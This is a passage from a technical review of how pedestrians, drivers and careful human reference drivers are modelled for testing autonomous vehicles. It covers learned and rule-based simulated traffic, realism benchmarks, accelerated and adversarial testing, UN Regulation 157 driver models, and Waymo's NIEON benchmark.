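| Accept gaps more often when the TTA is longer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accept gaps more often when the car is faster, at the same TTA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cross sooner in front of a yielding car if it is slow and near | Partly | Partly | Yes |
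| Cross sooner if the yielding car stops further away | No | Yes | Yes |

With perfect vision and no looming aversion, the simulated pedestrian immediately took every passable gap and showed none of the four patterns. Its average crossing times were off by 2.90 s. The error fell to 1.30 s with noisy vision alone, 0.94 s with looming aversion alone and 0.34 s with both. The evidence accumulation model of Pekkanen and colleagues had similar errors in the same experiment, so learning did not clearly improve accuracy here, though it removed the need to write a decision rule.

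The model with both limits used 40 fitted values, two per person. A version with one pair of values for everyone was nearly as accurate (off by 0.36 s) and had a better AIC (1098 against 1146), so the data do not justify a separate pair for each person.

The second pattern matters most for the theory. Earlier researchers described the effect of speed as a bias in judging TTA, whereas Wang and colleagues argue that it is the best response to noisy vision. In their model, estimates of TTA are more spread out for slower cars, so crossing in front of one is riskier. They admit that they cannot fully explain why. Errors in distance alone would make the estimates more spread out for faster cars, since an error of 12 m is 0.9 s of travel at 50 km/h and an error of 5 m is only 0.6 s at 30 km/h. The filter is a likelier source, because it seems to begin each trial with the same uncertainty about speed,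 in metres per second, for every car, and that uncertainty is proportionally larger for a slow one. If so, the explanation depends on how the researchers set up the filter as well as on human eyesight.

The conclusion that people need both limits also depends on how the researchers measured looming. They used $1/\tau$, which is the same for fast and slow cars at a given TTA, so looming aversion alone produced no effect of speed. An aversion to the growth rate of the image would have produced one. In this small sample, the effect of speed on gap acceptance was only a trend (p = 0.06 and 0.08), though larger studies have found it.

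Real crossing times varied more than the model's. The model also responded to visual noise in a way its developers could not readily explain. Its crossings were early with no noise, but a little noise delayed them more than a lot did. Its two parameters have clear meanings, and a researcher can change either and see the effect. But a neural network makes the decision, and nobody can trace it step by step, so the model offers a possible explanation of why people behave as they do without showing how they decide.

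### From a button to a walking body

The simulated pedestrian in this model decides once and then walks at a fixed speed. *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2026), a Leeds doctoral thesis that includes the earlier model, adds control over walking speed and a penalty for effort, so the pedestrian trades time against energy. The test data came from people who walked between two virtual cars in the Leeds pedestrian simulator.

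The volunteers collided with a car in 0.2% of trials, compared with 2.7% for the simulated pedestrian with both sensory and motor limits, and 4.0% and 4.4% for versions with only one kind of limit. Wang attributes the higher rates partly to randomness in the learning process. A simulated pedestrian that is hit more than 13 times as often as a real one would badly distort collision counts in virtual tests.

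### Drivers and pedestrians who learn together

In both models the car follows a fixed course, so there is no interaction as Markkula and colleagues define it. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) trains a pedestrian agent and a driver agent together in a simulated copy of a zebra crossing in Leeds. Each agent has its own network and learns in response to the other.

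Both see with noise, and the pedestrian also chooses where to look. By the formula the researchers took from studies of the retina, the visual noise is about 8 times as large 10° from the centre of gaze and 24 times as large at 30°. The pedestrian can change speed only at the start of a step. The driver's acceleration moves towards its target gradually:

$$a_t=a_{t-1}+\frac{a_{\text{target}}-a_{t-1}}{w}$$

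With $w=5$, a driver who decides to brake at 2 m/s² is braking at 0.4 m/s² after one simulation step and 1.3 m/s² after five. Because the recordings show each person only once, the researchers fitted the average and spread of four limits across the population, eight numbers in all, instead of fitting individuals.

The recordings contained 311 pedestrians and 49,167 vehicles, but only 34 encounters involved exactly one pedestrian and one vehicle for long enough to use. The table compares four versions of the model with behavioural cloning, a small network that learned to copy the recorded movements directly. The first column measures how improbable the simulated speeds, distances and other features would be among real road users, so lower values are better.

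| Model | Negative log-likelihood | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.92 | 5.92 | 11.54 |
| No human limits | 3.57 | 5.17 | 11.79 |
| Visual limits only | 3.28 | 4.60 | 11.36 |
| Motor limits only | 3.19 | 5.61 | 9.41 |
| Both | 2.42 | 2.87 | 5.41 |

Without motor limits, simulated pedestrians hurried across and always went first. With both kinds of limits, drivers sometimes yielded and sometimes did not, and pedestrians looked towards the approaching car although they received no reward for looking. The models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers fitted them on two thirds of the data and scored them on the rest.

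Beating this cloning network is a modest achievement, because it had only two layers of 64 units and 34 encounters are very few to learn from. Wang and colleagues did not test a constant-velocity model or a large predictor trained on other recordings. Even the best version was off by 2.87 m on average, and it usually let the pedestrian go first in encounters where the real driver had gone first. The study supports the claim that human limits help when data are scarce, but it does not show whether the results transfer to other settings, since every encounter took place at one crossing with pedestrians walking in one direction.

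### A mechanistic model as teacher

A mechanistic model can also supply the training data. Alahi and colleagues did something close to this when they tuned Social LSTM on crowds simulated with the social force model. For the encounter at the kerb, a researcher could run the evidence accumulation model of Pekkanen and colleagues 10,000 times with gaps between 2 and 7 s, record when each simulated pedestrian sets off, and train a network to predict those times from the car's motion. The training data would then contain as many 2 s gaps as 6 s gaps, unlike any recording of a street.

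A network trained on simulated pedestrians would also reproduce the simulation's errors. At a gap of 3.6 s, it would learn that about 40% of pedestrians cross in front of the car, many of them too late to clear the lane. Real recordings can correct this only if they are weighted heavily enough in training. If 25 of 100 real pedestrians crossed at this gap, a network trained on them and 10,000 simulated ones would predict that 39.9% cross. Counting each real pedestrian 100 times lowers this to 32.5%.

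The teacher remains as interpretable as before, and a researcher can measure how far the network departs from it in any situation. The network can learn to cover rare cases, but only if the teacher predicts them correctly. Wang uses the Commotions pedestrian model to generate difficult but plausible encounters, but to tune a vehicle's braking rather than to train a predictor.

### Do the old assumptions come back?

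Critics can argue that learning still leaves modellers guessing how people decide, because they now guess the reward and the limits instead of the decision rule. The pedestrian models support this criticism. The researchers set the rewards of 20 and −20 after manual trials, so that a pedestrian with perfect vision would cross sensibly. In the model with two learners, a driver who fails to yield at the zebra crossing loses 30 points, three quarters of the basic reward for arriving. That model therefore cannot explain why drivers yield, although it may explain how smoothly they do it.

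Wang's thesis tests part of the objection. It retrains all four versions of the first model with crossing rewards of 4, 20 and 100 and with time penalties of 0.002, 0.01 and 0.05. The ranking of the versions did not change with rewards of 4 or 20. With a reward of 100, pedestrians crossed more aggressively and some versions fitted human behaviour less well. Changing the time penalty had less effect.

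The discount factor probably explains why. If it applies at every 0.1 s step, the pedestrian loses about 1.9 of the 20 points by waiting one second, while the explicit time penalty subtracts at most 0.1. Most of the pedestrian's impatience would then come from the discount factor, which the thesis does not vary.

The assumptions are at least few and explicit, and some are more general than a decision rule. Noise in human vision should be similar on any street, so a researcher can fit it in one place and test it in another. A 30-point penalty at one zebra crossing is not general in this way, and Wang accepts that a new setting may need a different reward. Inferring the reward from recordings would remove some of the guesswork. But when Wang, Dogar and Markkula tried to fit just the time penalty along with the human limits, training took much longer and became less stable, so they went back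 to setting the penalty by hand.

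## Which models should play the other road users in simulated tests?

Developers could measure an autonomous vehicle's safety simply by driving it until the statistics are clear, but fatal crashes are so rare that this takes a very long time. If they occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $\lambda$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

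$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death could therefore still have a true rate of 3 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), puts the rate for human drivers at 1.09. Showing that a vehicle's rate is lower requires $n$ to be at least 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* cites a much larger estimate, 6.62 billion km, for proving that a vehicle is about twice as good as human drivers, based on German fatality figures.

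Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). That is just short of RAND's figure, but RAND's calculation assumes that the vehicle stays the same throughout, and Waymo changed its software during those miles. Miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. Developers can test a new version in millions of simulated encounters before it reaches a street, but the results depend on the models that play the other road users.

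### What each kind of traffic gets wrong

The simplest simulators replay a recording, so every road user except the vehicle under test moves exactly as recorded. Suppose the recorded car drove at 13.9 m/s with another car 15 m behind it. If the vehicle under test takes its place but slows to 10 m/s for a pedestrian at the kerb, the replayed car behind keeps its speed and hits it 3.8 s later. A tester has to discard this crash, because almost any real driver would have slowed too. Replay can also hide a failure, which is harder to notice, because a pedestrian who waited for the recorded car will also wait for a vehicle that has failed to detect them. *WorldOcc* (2026) makes a similar objection to NAVSIM, a benchmark that replays recordings over short periods.

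Rule-based drivers, such as those that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), react to the vehicle under test. In the nuPlan benchmark, they start from recorded positions and follow the centre of their lane. They don't edge around obstacles or misjudge gaps, so the vehicle never has to cope with either. The benchmark's pedestrians and cyclists don't react to the vehicle, although they are the road users a car can most easily hurt. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that describes the benchmark, explains that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

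Learned agents react to other road users and vary in their behaviour, but they can become implausible as a simulation goes on. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that by the end of 8 s its simulated road users were off the road 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as recorded ones. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) compares seven learned simulators on nuPlan recordings and reports a collision rate of 8% for its own and 24% to 37% for the other six. When a separate rule-based planner drove the car, it still collided with AutoWorld's agents at a rate of 10%. A tester would have to work out which of those collisions were due to the planner.

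Pourkeshavarz and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data, which usually contain only maps and the tracks of road users. A driver who slows before a blind corner is responding to what the corner hides, but a network trained on tracks learns the slowing without its cause. In scenes where many road users were hidden from the car, AutoWorld, which also learns from laser scans of the street, had a collision rate of 15%, compared with 58% for a version trained on tracks alone.

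The choice of traffic model can change which planner scores best in a test. *nuPlan-R* (2025) scored the same planners among IDM drivers and among drivers simulated by learned models. The table shows three of the results, and higher scores are better.

| What drove the car under test | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
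|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PlanTF, a learned planner | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |

On the hard scenes, the rule-based planner led by 15 points in IDM traffic and trailed by 6 in learned traffic. The learned traffic is probably more realistic, because recorded human driving, which had worked on the real street, scored much better in it than in IDM traffic. Traffic that gave way to everybody would also raise that score, but it would not have lowered the rule-based planner's score by 8 points.

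### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge is the main public test of simulated traffic. An entrant receives a map and 1 s of recorded movement, and must simulate 32 versions of the next 8 s for every car, cyclist and pedestrian, including Waymo's own vehicle. The entrant must generate that vehicle's movements step by step and separately from everyone else's, so that a tester could in principle replace the simulated vehicle with a new version of the driving software.

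The score uses ten features in three groups. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration, and how fast the road user turns and changes its turning), three describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest road user and time to collision), and three describe adherence to the map (leaving the road, distance to its edge and running red lights). For each feature, the scoring software estimates the likelihood of the recorded value from the 32 simulated ones. If the real pedestrian was still standing after 2 s, the likelihood is about 0.75 when the simulated pedestrian was standing in 24 of the 32 futures, and about 0.06 when it was standing in only two. The score is a weighted average of these likelihoods, between 0 and 1, and collisions have a larger weight than most features, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

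The scores for SMART-R1, DecompGAIL and AutoWorld come from the comparison by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, and the others from Lu and colleagues.

| Simulated traffic | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.3985 |
| Agents of Lu and colleagues | 0.7145 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 |
| The recorded future itself | 0.8330 |

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a rule-based simulator with far fewer parameters than the learned models it was compared with. This result uses the 2024 version of the score, so it isn't directly comparable with results from other versions, but it suggests that rules alone can achieve much of the performance of learned models.

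The scores of the best three models are 0.0007 apart, and it is unclear what such a difference means for a test. Cornelisse (2025), in *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, finds it hard to tell how much better even 0.78 is than 0.76. One reason is that a rare collision barely lowers the score. If a recorded pedestrian crossed safely but a car hits the simulated one in one of the 32 futures, the likelihood of "no collision" is 31/32. The simulator therefore loses only about 3% on that feature, although a real street where cars hit one pedestrian in 32 would be extremely dangerous.

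Simulated road users with better scores or lower displacement error can still collide more often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the agents with the highest score, 0.755, collided more and completed fewer of their journeys than agents that scored 0.725, which had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. In *Apollo World* (2026), fine-tuning learned agents with rewards cut their collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60% but raised their average displacement error from 0.74 to 0.78 m. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds a second test to the official score, which covers only selected road users. The added test counts collisions, departures from the road and broken traffic rules among all moving road users.

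Testers may also want to simulate a particular kind of driver, such as a cautious one. Lu and colleagues' agents have a lower realism score than the leading models, but a tester can adjust how much weight each agent gives to safety, staying on the road, speed and smoothness. In an early version, 76% of the agents stood still when set to avoid high speeds, so the researchers now check for stalling whenever they adjust a setting.

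### Human statistics, inhuman driving

In an October 2026 study, Jiang and colleagues found that the most human-like models are not always the best training partners for a robot. Their results also show how misleading statistical likeness to people can be. They fitted six models of motorway drivers to recordings from Germany. Three were rule-based, combining a car-following formula with the lane-change rule MOBIL, and three were neural networks that learned to copy the recorded accelerations. Two further models accelerated and steered at random. The last column of the table shows how far each model's speeds, accelerations and following distances differ from those of real drivers, so lower values mean a closer match.

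| Driver model | Crashed | Left the road | Difference from human statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |
| IDM | 0.06% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Simple network | 63% | 75% | 0.03 |
| Network that predicts several possible actions | 49% | 41% | 0.10 |
| Attention network | 45% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Random | 91% | 52% | 0.05 |
| Random, with wilder steering | 98% | 87% | 0.06 |

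By this measure, a driver who steers at random resembles people more closely than the IDM does. The measure compares how often each speed or acceleration occurs but ignores when. A driver who brakes as often and as hard as real people, but at the wrong moments, gets a perfect score even though they soon crash. The ranking of the models changed when the researchers used other measures or summarized the trajectories differently.

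Jiang and colleagues then trained simulated autonomous vehicles by trial and error, each among one kind of driver, and tested them among all eight. Vehicles trained among the crash-prone networks did fairly well among rule-based drivers, but those trained among rule-based drivers did worse among the networks. Even in IDM traffic, the vehicle trained among IDM drivers did worse than those trained among the other two rule-based models or any of the networks. The researchers suspect that training among difficult drivers makes a vehicle more robust. But vehicles trained among the random drivers did badly, so difficulty alone is not enough.

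The networks' crash rates should not count against learned traffic in general, because these networks were fairly small and learned to copy one action at a time, without practice at correcting their own errors. The best current agents get that practice, and the 0.60% in *Apollo World* shows how much it can help.

### Making danger common

Testing in realistic traffic is slow because dangerous events are rare. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, made dangerous behaviour more frequent and then corrected for the increase. Their simulated drivers behave normally most of the time, but at critical moments a neural network raises the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. The researchers trained this network on data with the uneventful moments removed, since those contain almost no information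 about crashes. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while a computer fed it simulated traffic. They report that the method needs between 1,000 and 100,000 times less driving than ordinary testing.

The correction is called importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an encounter $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, the estimated collision rate over $n$ encounters is

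$$\hat r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if encounter $i$ ended in a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that 3 in 10,000 pedestrians at the kerb step out in front of a car 2 s away, and the vehicle under test hits one in ten of them. In 1,000 ordinary encounters, a tester would probably see nobody step out. The accelerated test makes 30% of pedestrians step out, so 1,000 encounters produce about 300 such cases and 30 collisions. Each collision is weighted by 0.0003 / 0.3 = 0.001, so the estimated rate is 30 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 3 collisions per 100,000 encounters. Ordinary testing would need about a million encounters to produce 30 collisions.

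The correction relies on knowing $p$. If pedestrians actually step out twice as often as assumed, the true rate is twice the estimate, and recordings contain too few near-crashes to establish $p$. The correction also fails if the test never includes some dangerous behaviour, because weighting cannot account for cases that never occurred. Finally, it can be unstable. The 700 pedestrians who wait each have a weight of 0.9997 / 0.7, or about 1.4. If the car mounted the kerb and hit one of them, that collision would add about 1.4 in 1,000 to the estimate, nearly 50 times the contribution of all the other collisions combined.

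### Searching for difficult pedestrians

Adversarial testing looks only for cases that a vehicle handles badly, without estimating how often they occur. Some researchers train simulated pedestrians to collide with the car. Such a collision may reveal nothing about the car. If someone steps out when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 0.8 s away, the car has 11 m left to stop but needs 12 m, even if it brakes at 8 m/s² without delay.

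In a Leeds thesis, Wang tried to find test cases that are difficult but humanly plausible, using the Commotions pedestrian model of Markkula and colleagues at a zebra crossing in the CARLA simulator. Wang first compared this cognitive model with CARLA's own pedestrian, which walks towards its destination and stops if it detects a vehicle close by, without judging speeds or gaps. The car was driven by either CARLA's built-in driver or Autoware, an open-source driving system, and approached at 30 km/h with a time to arrival (TTA) of 6, 10, 14 or 18 s. The pedestrian started 2 m back from the kerb, so it had less time to cross than these TTAs suggest.

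CARLA's pedestrian had several collisions, most at TTAs of 10 to 14 s. The share of Commotions pedestrians who crossed first rose from about 10% at 6 s to nearly 100% at 18 s, as one would expect of people, and none of them had a collision. But this model was run only 160 times, so by the 3/n rule its collision rate could still be as high as almost 2%.

Wang then drew 100 Commotions pedestrians with different parameter values and searched for the arrival time that produced the closest encounter with each one. The thesis measures closeness by post-encroachment time (PET), the time between the first and second party passing the crossing point. PET fell below 1.5 s for eight of the 100, mostly at TTAs of 6 to 10 s, but these eight did not behave riskily every time.

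Wang used those eight cases to tune the distance at which CARLA's driver makes an emergency stop, aiming to lose as little time as possible while keeping PET above 1.5 s and braking below 2.5 m/s². For comparison, Wang also tuned it on randomly chosen Commotions pedestrians and on an existing "jaywalker" model, whose pedestrians may dash out, freeze in the road or turn back. The table shows how each version did with the full set of 100 pedestrians.

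| Pedestrians used for tuning | Mean PET | Lowest PET | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| The eight riskiest Commotions pedestrians | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random Commotions pedestrians | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the jaywalker made the car overcautious, and Wang concludes that plausible adversaries are better for tuning than exaggerated ones. The evidence for tuning on the riskiest pedestrians rather than random ones is weaker. Random pedestrians gave a higher mean PET and less hard braking, while the riskiest ones did better on the lowest PET, which depends on one encounter. The 100 test cases also included the eight used for tuning, which favours the version tuned on the riskiest pedestrians.

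It is unclear whether the eight risky pedestrians are plausible. The search changed only when the car arrived, not how each pedestrian decides, and the Commotions model has reproduced how real people behave at crossings. But researchers fitted and tested the model on encounters that ended safely, so nobody knows whether it misjudges gaps in the way that people who get hit do. A worst-case search also tends to find the model's own mistakes. Wang acknowledges that the data contain no collisions and does not claim that the method reproduces real crash rates. Testers could check such cases by putting volunteers in a pedestrian simulator with the same approaching car, to see whether anyone sets off when the model does.

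Some real jaywalkers do panic and freeze or turn back. However, the model simulates this without accounting for who does so, when or how often. A car should be able to cope with such a person, but if a developer tunes its everyday braking on them, it will stop for everyone.

### What a pass shows

Suppose a new software version completes a million simulated encounters with pedestrians at the kerb without a collision. By the 3/n rule, its collision rate is below 3 per million, but only among pedestrians like the simulated ones. If no simulated pedestrian ever steps out in front of a car 2 s away, while 3 in 10,000 real pedestrians do and the car hits a tenth of them, the real rate is 30 per million.

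A vehicle that passes a test against replayed traffic has avoided road users who did not react to it. A pass is good evidence as long as the vehicle stays close to the speed and path of the recorded car, but once it departs from them, neither a pass nor a crash means much.

Rule-based traffic is more useful for finding faults in a vehicle than for showing that it is safe. The rule-based drivers in Jiang and colleagues' study almost never crashed on their own, so a collision in a test with them suggests a fault in the vehicle under test. A pass shows only that the vehicle copes with orderly, attentive drivers.

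Learned models come closest to reproducing everyday traffic. Passing a test with them is reasonable evidence that the vehicle can merge, yield and keep moving among people behaving as usual. It is weak evidence about emergencies, because the models learned from recordings that contain few of them. When the vehicle fails a test, a tester has to inspect the failure to see whether the vehicle or a simulated road user caused it.

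Cognitive models such as Commotions can produce hesitation and misjudged gaps by modelling their causes, which makes them the better choice for close encounters with a pedestrian. So far they can simulate only one pedestrian meeting one car. When a vehicle passes an adversarial search, the result shows that the search found no failure, not how often the vehicle would fail. Accelerated testing does estimate a failure rate, but the estimate is only as reliable as the assumed frequency of dangerous behaviour.

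For now, a sensible test programme would use learned agents for most of the simulated miles and cognitive models for the close encounters that those models can handle. It would also test the same software against at least two traffic models. If the ranking of two software versions depends on the traffic model, as the ranking of planners did in *nuPlan-R*, the developer does not yet know which version is safer.

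## Which model should stand for the careful human driver a vehicle is judged against?

Simulated traffic can show roughly how often a vehicle crashes, but after a particular crash, people ask whether a careful human driver would have avoided it. Computing an answer requires describing that driver in numbers, which manufacturers, regulators and injured people will all dispute. Mechanistic models suit this job because their parameters include how long the driver takes to respond and how hard the driver then brakes. An engineer can compare a response time of 1 s with those of volunteers in a driving simulator.

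*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* takes "careful" to mean that the driver recognizes a risk in time and "competent" to mean that the driver then handles the car well. A reference driver who notices risks late would set too low a standard, and one who is too careful would hold up traffic. Everyday driving rarely shows how well someone can brake, so the survey favors data from skilled drivers in critical situations.

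### The two drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane keeping systems to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. These systems drive a car on a motorway at up to 130 km/h while a human stays ready to take over. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. An annex offers two driver models as guidance on which crashes a competent and careful driver could prevent when another car cuts in, when the car ahead moves aside to reveal a slower one, and when the car ahead brakes.

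The first model came from Japanese experts, who set its parameters from emergency braking tests with trained drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, describe what it does when a car cuts in:

- **Notice.** The driver notices the other car once it is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane.
- **React.** The driver needs 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking.
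- **Brake.** The driver brakes only if the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 s. Braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 s.

These numbers are easy to apply. At 50 km/h, this driver covers 16 m before braking and another 17 m before stopping, 33 m in all. The driver could therefore avoid a pedestrian who stepped out 36 m ahead but not one who stepped out 25 m ahead, although the regulation does not cover pedestrians. The numbers are harder to justify, because the regulation does not explain where they come from, and readers have to look for the reasons in a separate document from the Japanese car industry.

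The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the other car's path and computes two scores between 0 and 1 instead of applying fixed thresholds for danger. One score is for driving that is not defensive enough and the other is for an imminent crash. While the second score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the first, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². Once a crash is imminent, braking can reach 6 m/s², but neither this model nor the first can steer.

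### How they compare with real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their own cars for up to three years. In each case a slower car had cut in abruptly and the driver had braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the reconstruction, kept the car at constant speed and let a model take over. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

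| | Real drivers | Japanese model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical start of braking, compared with the real driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The Japanese model did not brake in four cases, none of which ended in a crash, so its percentages and timing come from the other 34.

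An example shows why the modeled driver reacts late. If the lane is 3.5 m wide and the other car 1.8 m wide, the other car is 0.475 m from the lane marking when the modeled driver notices it, and the driver takes another 1.15 s to react. By then, a car drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s is 0.1 m over the line, and one swerving at 1.5 m/s is 1.25 m over it. Real drivers respond faster in more urgent situations, but the model's delay is fixed. All three of its crashes involved a car moving sideways relatively fast.

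The fuzzy model, by contrast, errs by braking too early. It braked more than 2 s before the real driver in five cases, and once while the other car was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues suspect that it reacts to small sideways movements that competent drivers ignore.

If a model brakes too late, it classifies some preventable crashes as unpreventable, and the vehicle is not held responsible for them, while a model that brakes too early can classify unpreventable crashes as preventable. For example, if the other car drifts slightly and then swerves two seconds later, the fuzzy model has already slowed by the time of the swerve. It avoids a crash that an attentive human might not, so the vehicle has to meet a stricter standard than the regulation states.

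The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Japanese model because, by definition, the human avoided a crash in every near-crash. Only three of the 685 events in the first selection were crashes. Drivers who responded as slowly as the model and hit the other car would mostly be missing from the sample, so "three crashes against none" overstates the difference. The half-second median delay is biased the same way, though probably less. The researchers also left out drivers who steered, because the models cannot steer. They recommend testing reference drivers on crashes as well as near-crashes.

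Earlier work raised similar doubts about relying on a single model. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with the probability that a skilled, attentive driver cannot avoid the collision. It finds that this probability depends strongly on the driver model, and suggests tuning the model to results from real people in a simulator. The choice of test cases matters too. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) objects that Regulation 157 reduces each situation to a few parameters without considering whether they are the right ones. A recorded car may drift, pause and then swerve, while a simplified one may cross the line at a steady speed, and the fuzzy model would respond quite differently to the two.

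### What the law requires in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for automated driving in general, including cars with no human ready to take over. According to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, and has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

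Both texts require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they set no fixed performance figures. A manufacturer has to argue in a safety case that its vehicle meets this standard, with support from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. UN News (2026) adds that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, which would presumably apply to a simulated reference driver.

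Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

How a manufacturer should show that it meets the human standard is still under discussion. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules. Another draft listed there calls the careful driver a "technology-neutral comparator". It allows both reference drivers and approaches that describe good behaviour, and presumes neither to be better. Manufacturers could therefore choose different reference drivers. Working groups expect at least two rounds of amendments to the new rules.

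British law has long defined careless driving as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply this standard to everything the driver did, including how fast they approached a hazard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the detail to a Statement of Safety Principles. In a report for the Department for Transport, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues recommend detailed outcome measures for deployed vehicles and more research on how to explain the benchmark to the public.

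The legal standard is therefore wider than the models in Regulation 157, which apply only after another car does something wrong. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) similarly criticizes virtual testing in general for concentrating on avoiding collisions and lacking a comprehensive way to assess good driving.

### Starting the clock at surprise

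Giving the reference driver a fixed response time also raises the problem of when that time starts. In a laboratory, a light turns red at a known moment, but in traffic a car may drift for a second before anyone could tell that it is changing lanes.

Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed an answer, which *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarizes. Drivers constantly expect certain things of other road users. The clock starts when the first evidence appears that contradicts those expectations and calls for a response. The evidence then accumulates until the driver responds. The active inference model from Delft and Waymo works on the same principle, but the simpler version that Waymo uses for testing needs only a straight line:

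$$t_R=c+m\,R$$

Here $t_R$ is the response time and $R$ is the ramp-up time, roughly the time from the first surprising evidence to an obvious conflict. The constants $c$ and $m$ come from a fit to SHRP2 recordings of crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers were looking at the road.

With invented values of $c=0.6$ s and $m=0.7$, a driver responds after 2.0 s to a lane change that takes 2 s to become obvious. If a child appears from behind a parked van and the conflict is obvious within 0.4 s, the driver responds after about 0.9 s. Olleja and colleagues found that the models in Regulation 157 lack this dependence on urgency.

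Waymo calls the resulting reference driver NIEON, for a non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict. NIEON is better than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo can also make NIEON stricter by changing the intercept $c$, which, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), is much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Waymo chooses $c$ for each group of scenarios according to the risk it considers acceptable, then compares its vehicle with NIEON on collisions and on collisions that cause injury.

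John Scanlon and other Waymo researchers applied NIEON to reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, putting it in the role of a driver responding to someone else's mistake. It prevented 62.5% of the crashes, while Waymo's own software prevented 75%. Few crashes were reconstructed, so the difference is only a handful of cases. NIEON's figure is arguably more important, since it implies that attention alone would have prevented most of these deaths.

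Waymo thus builds both the vehicle and the driver model it is compared with, and sets how strict the comparison is. It has at least published the method, so outsiders can challenge it. A more basic limit is that the test covers only conflicts that another road user starts, so it measures how well the vehicle reacts but not whether it should have been driving differently beforehand.

### The collision in Santa Monica

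That restriction matters for the Santa Monica collision. The car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model behind that estimate is presumably NIEON, because in the copy of the statement in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the words "peer-reviewed model" link to Waymo's 2022 post on benchmarking.

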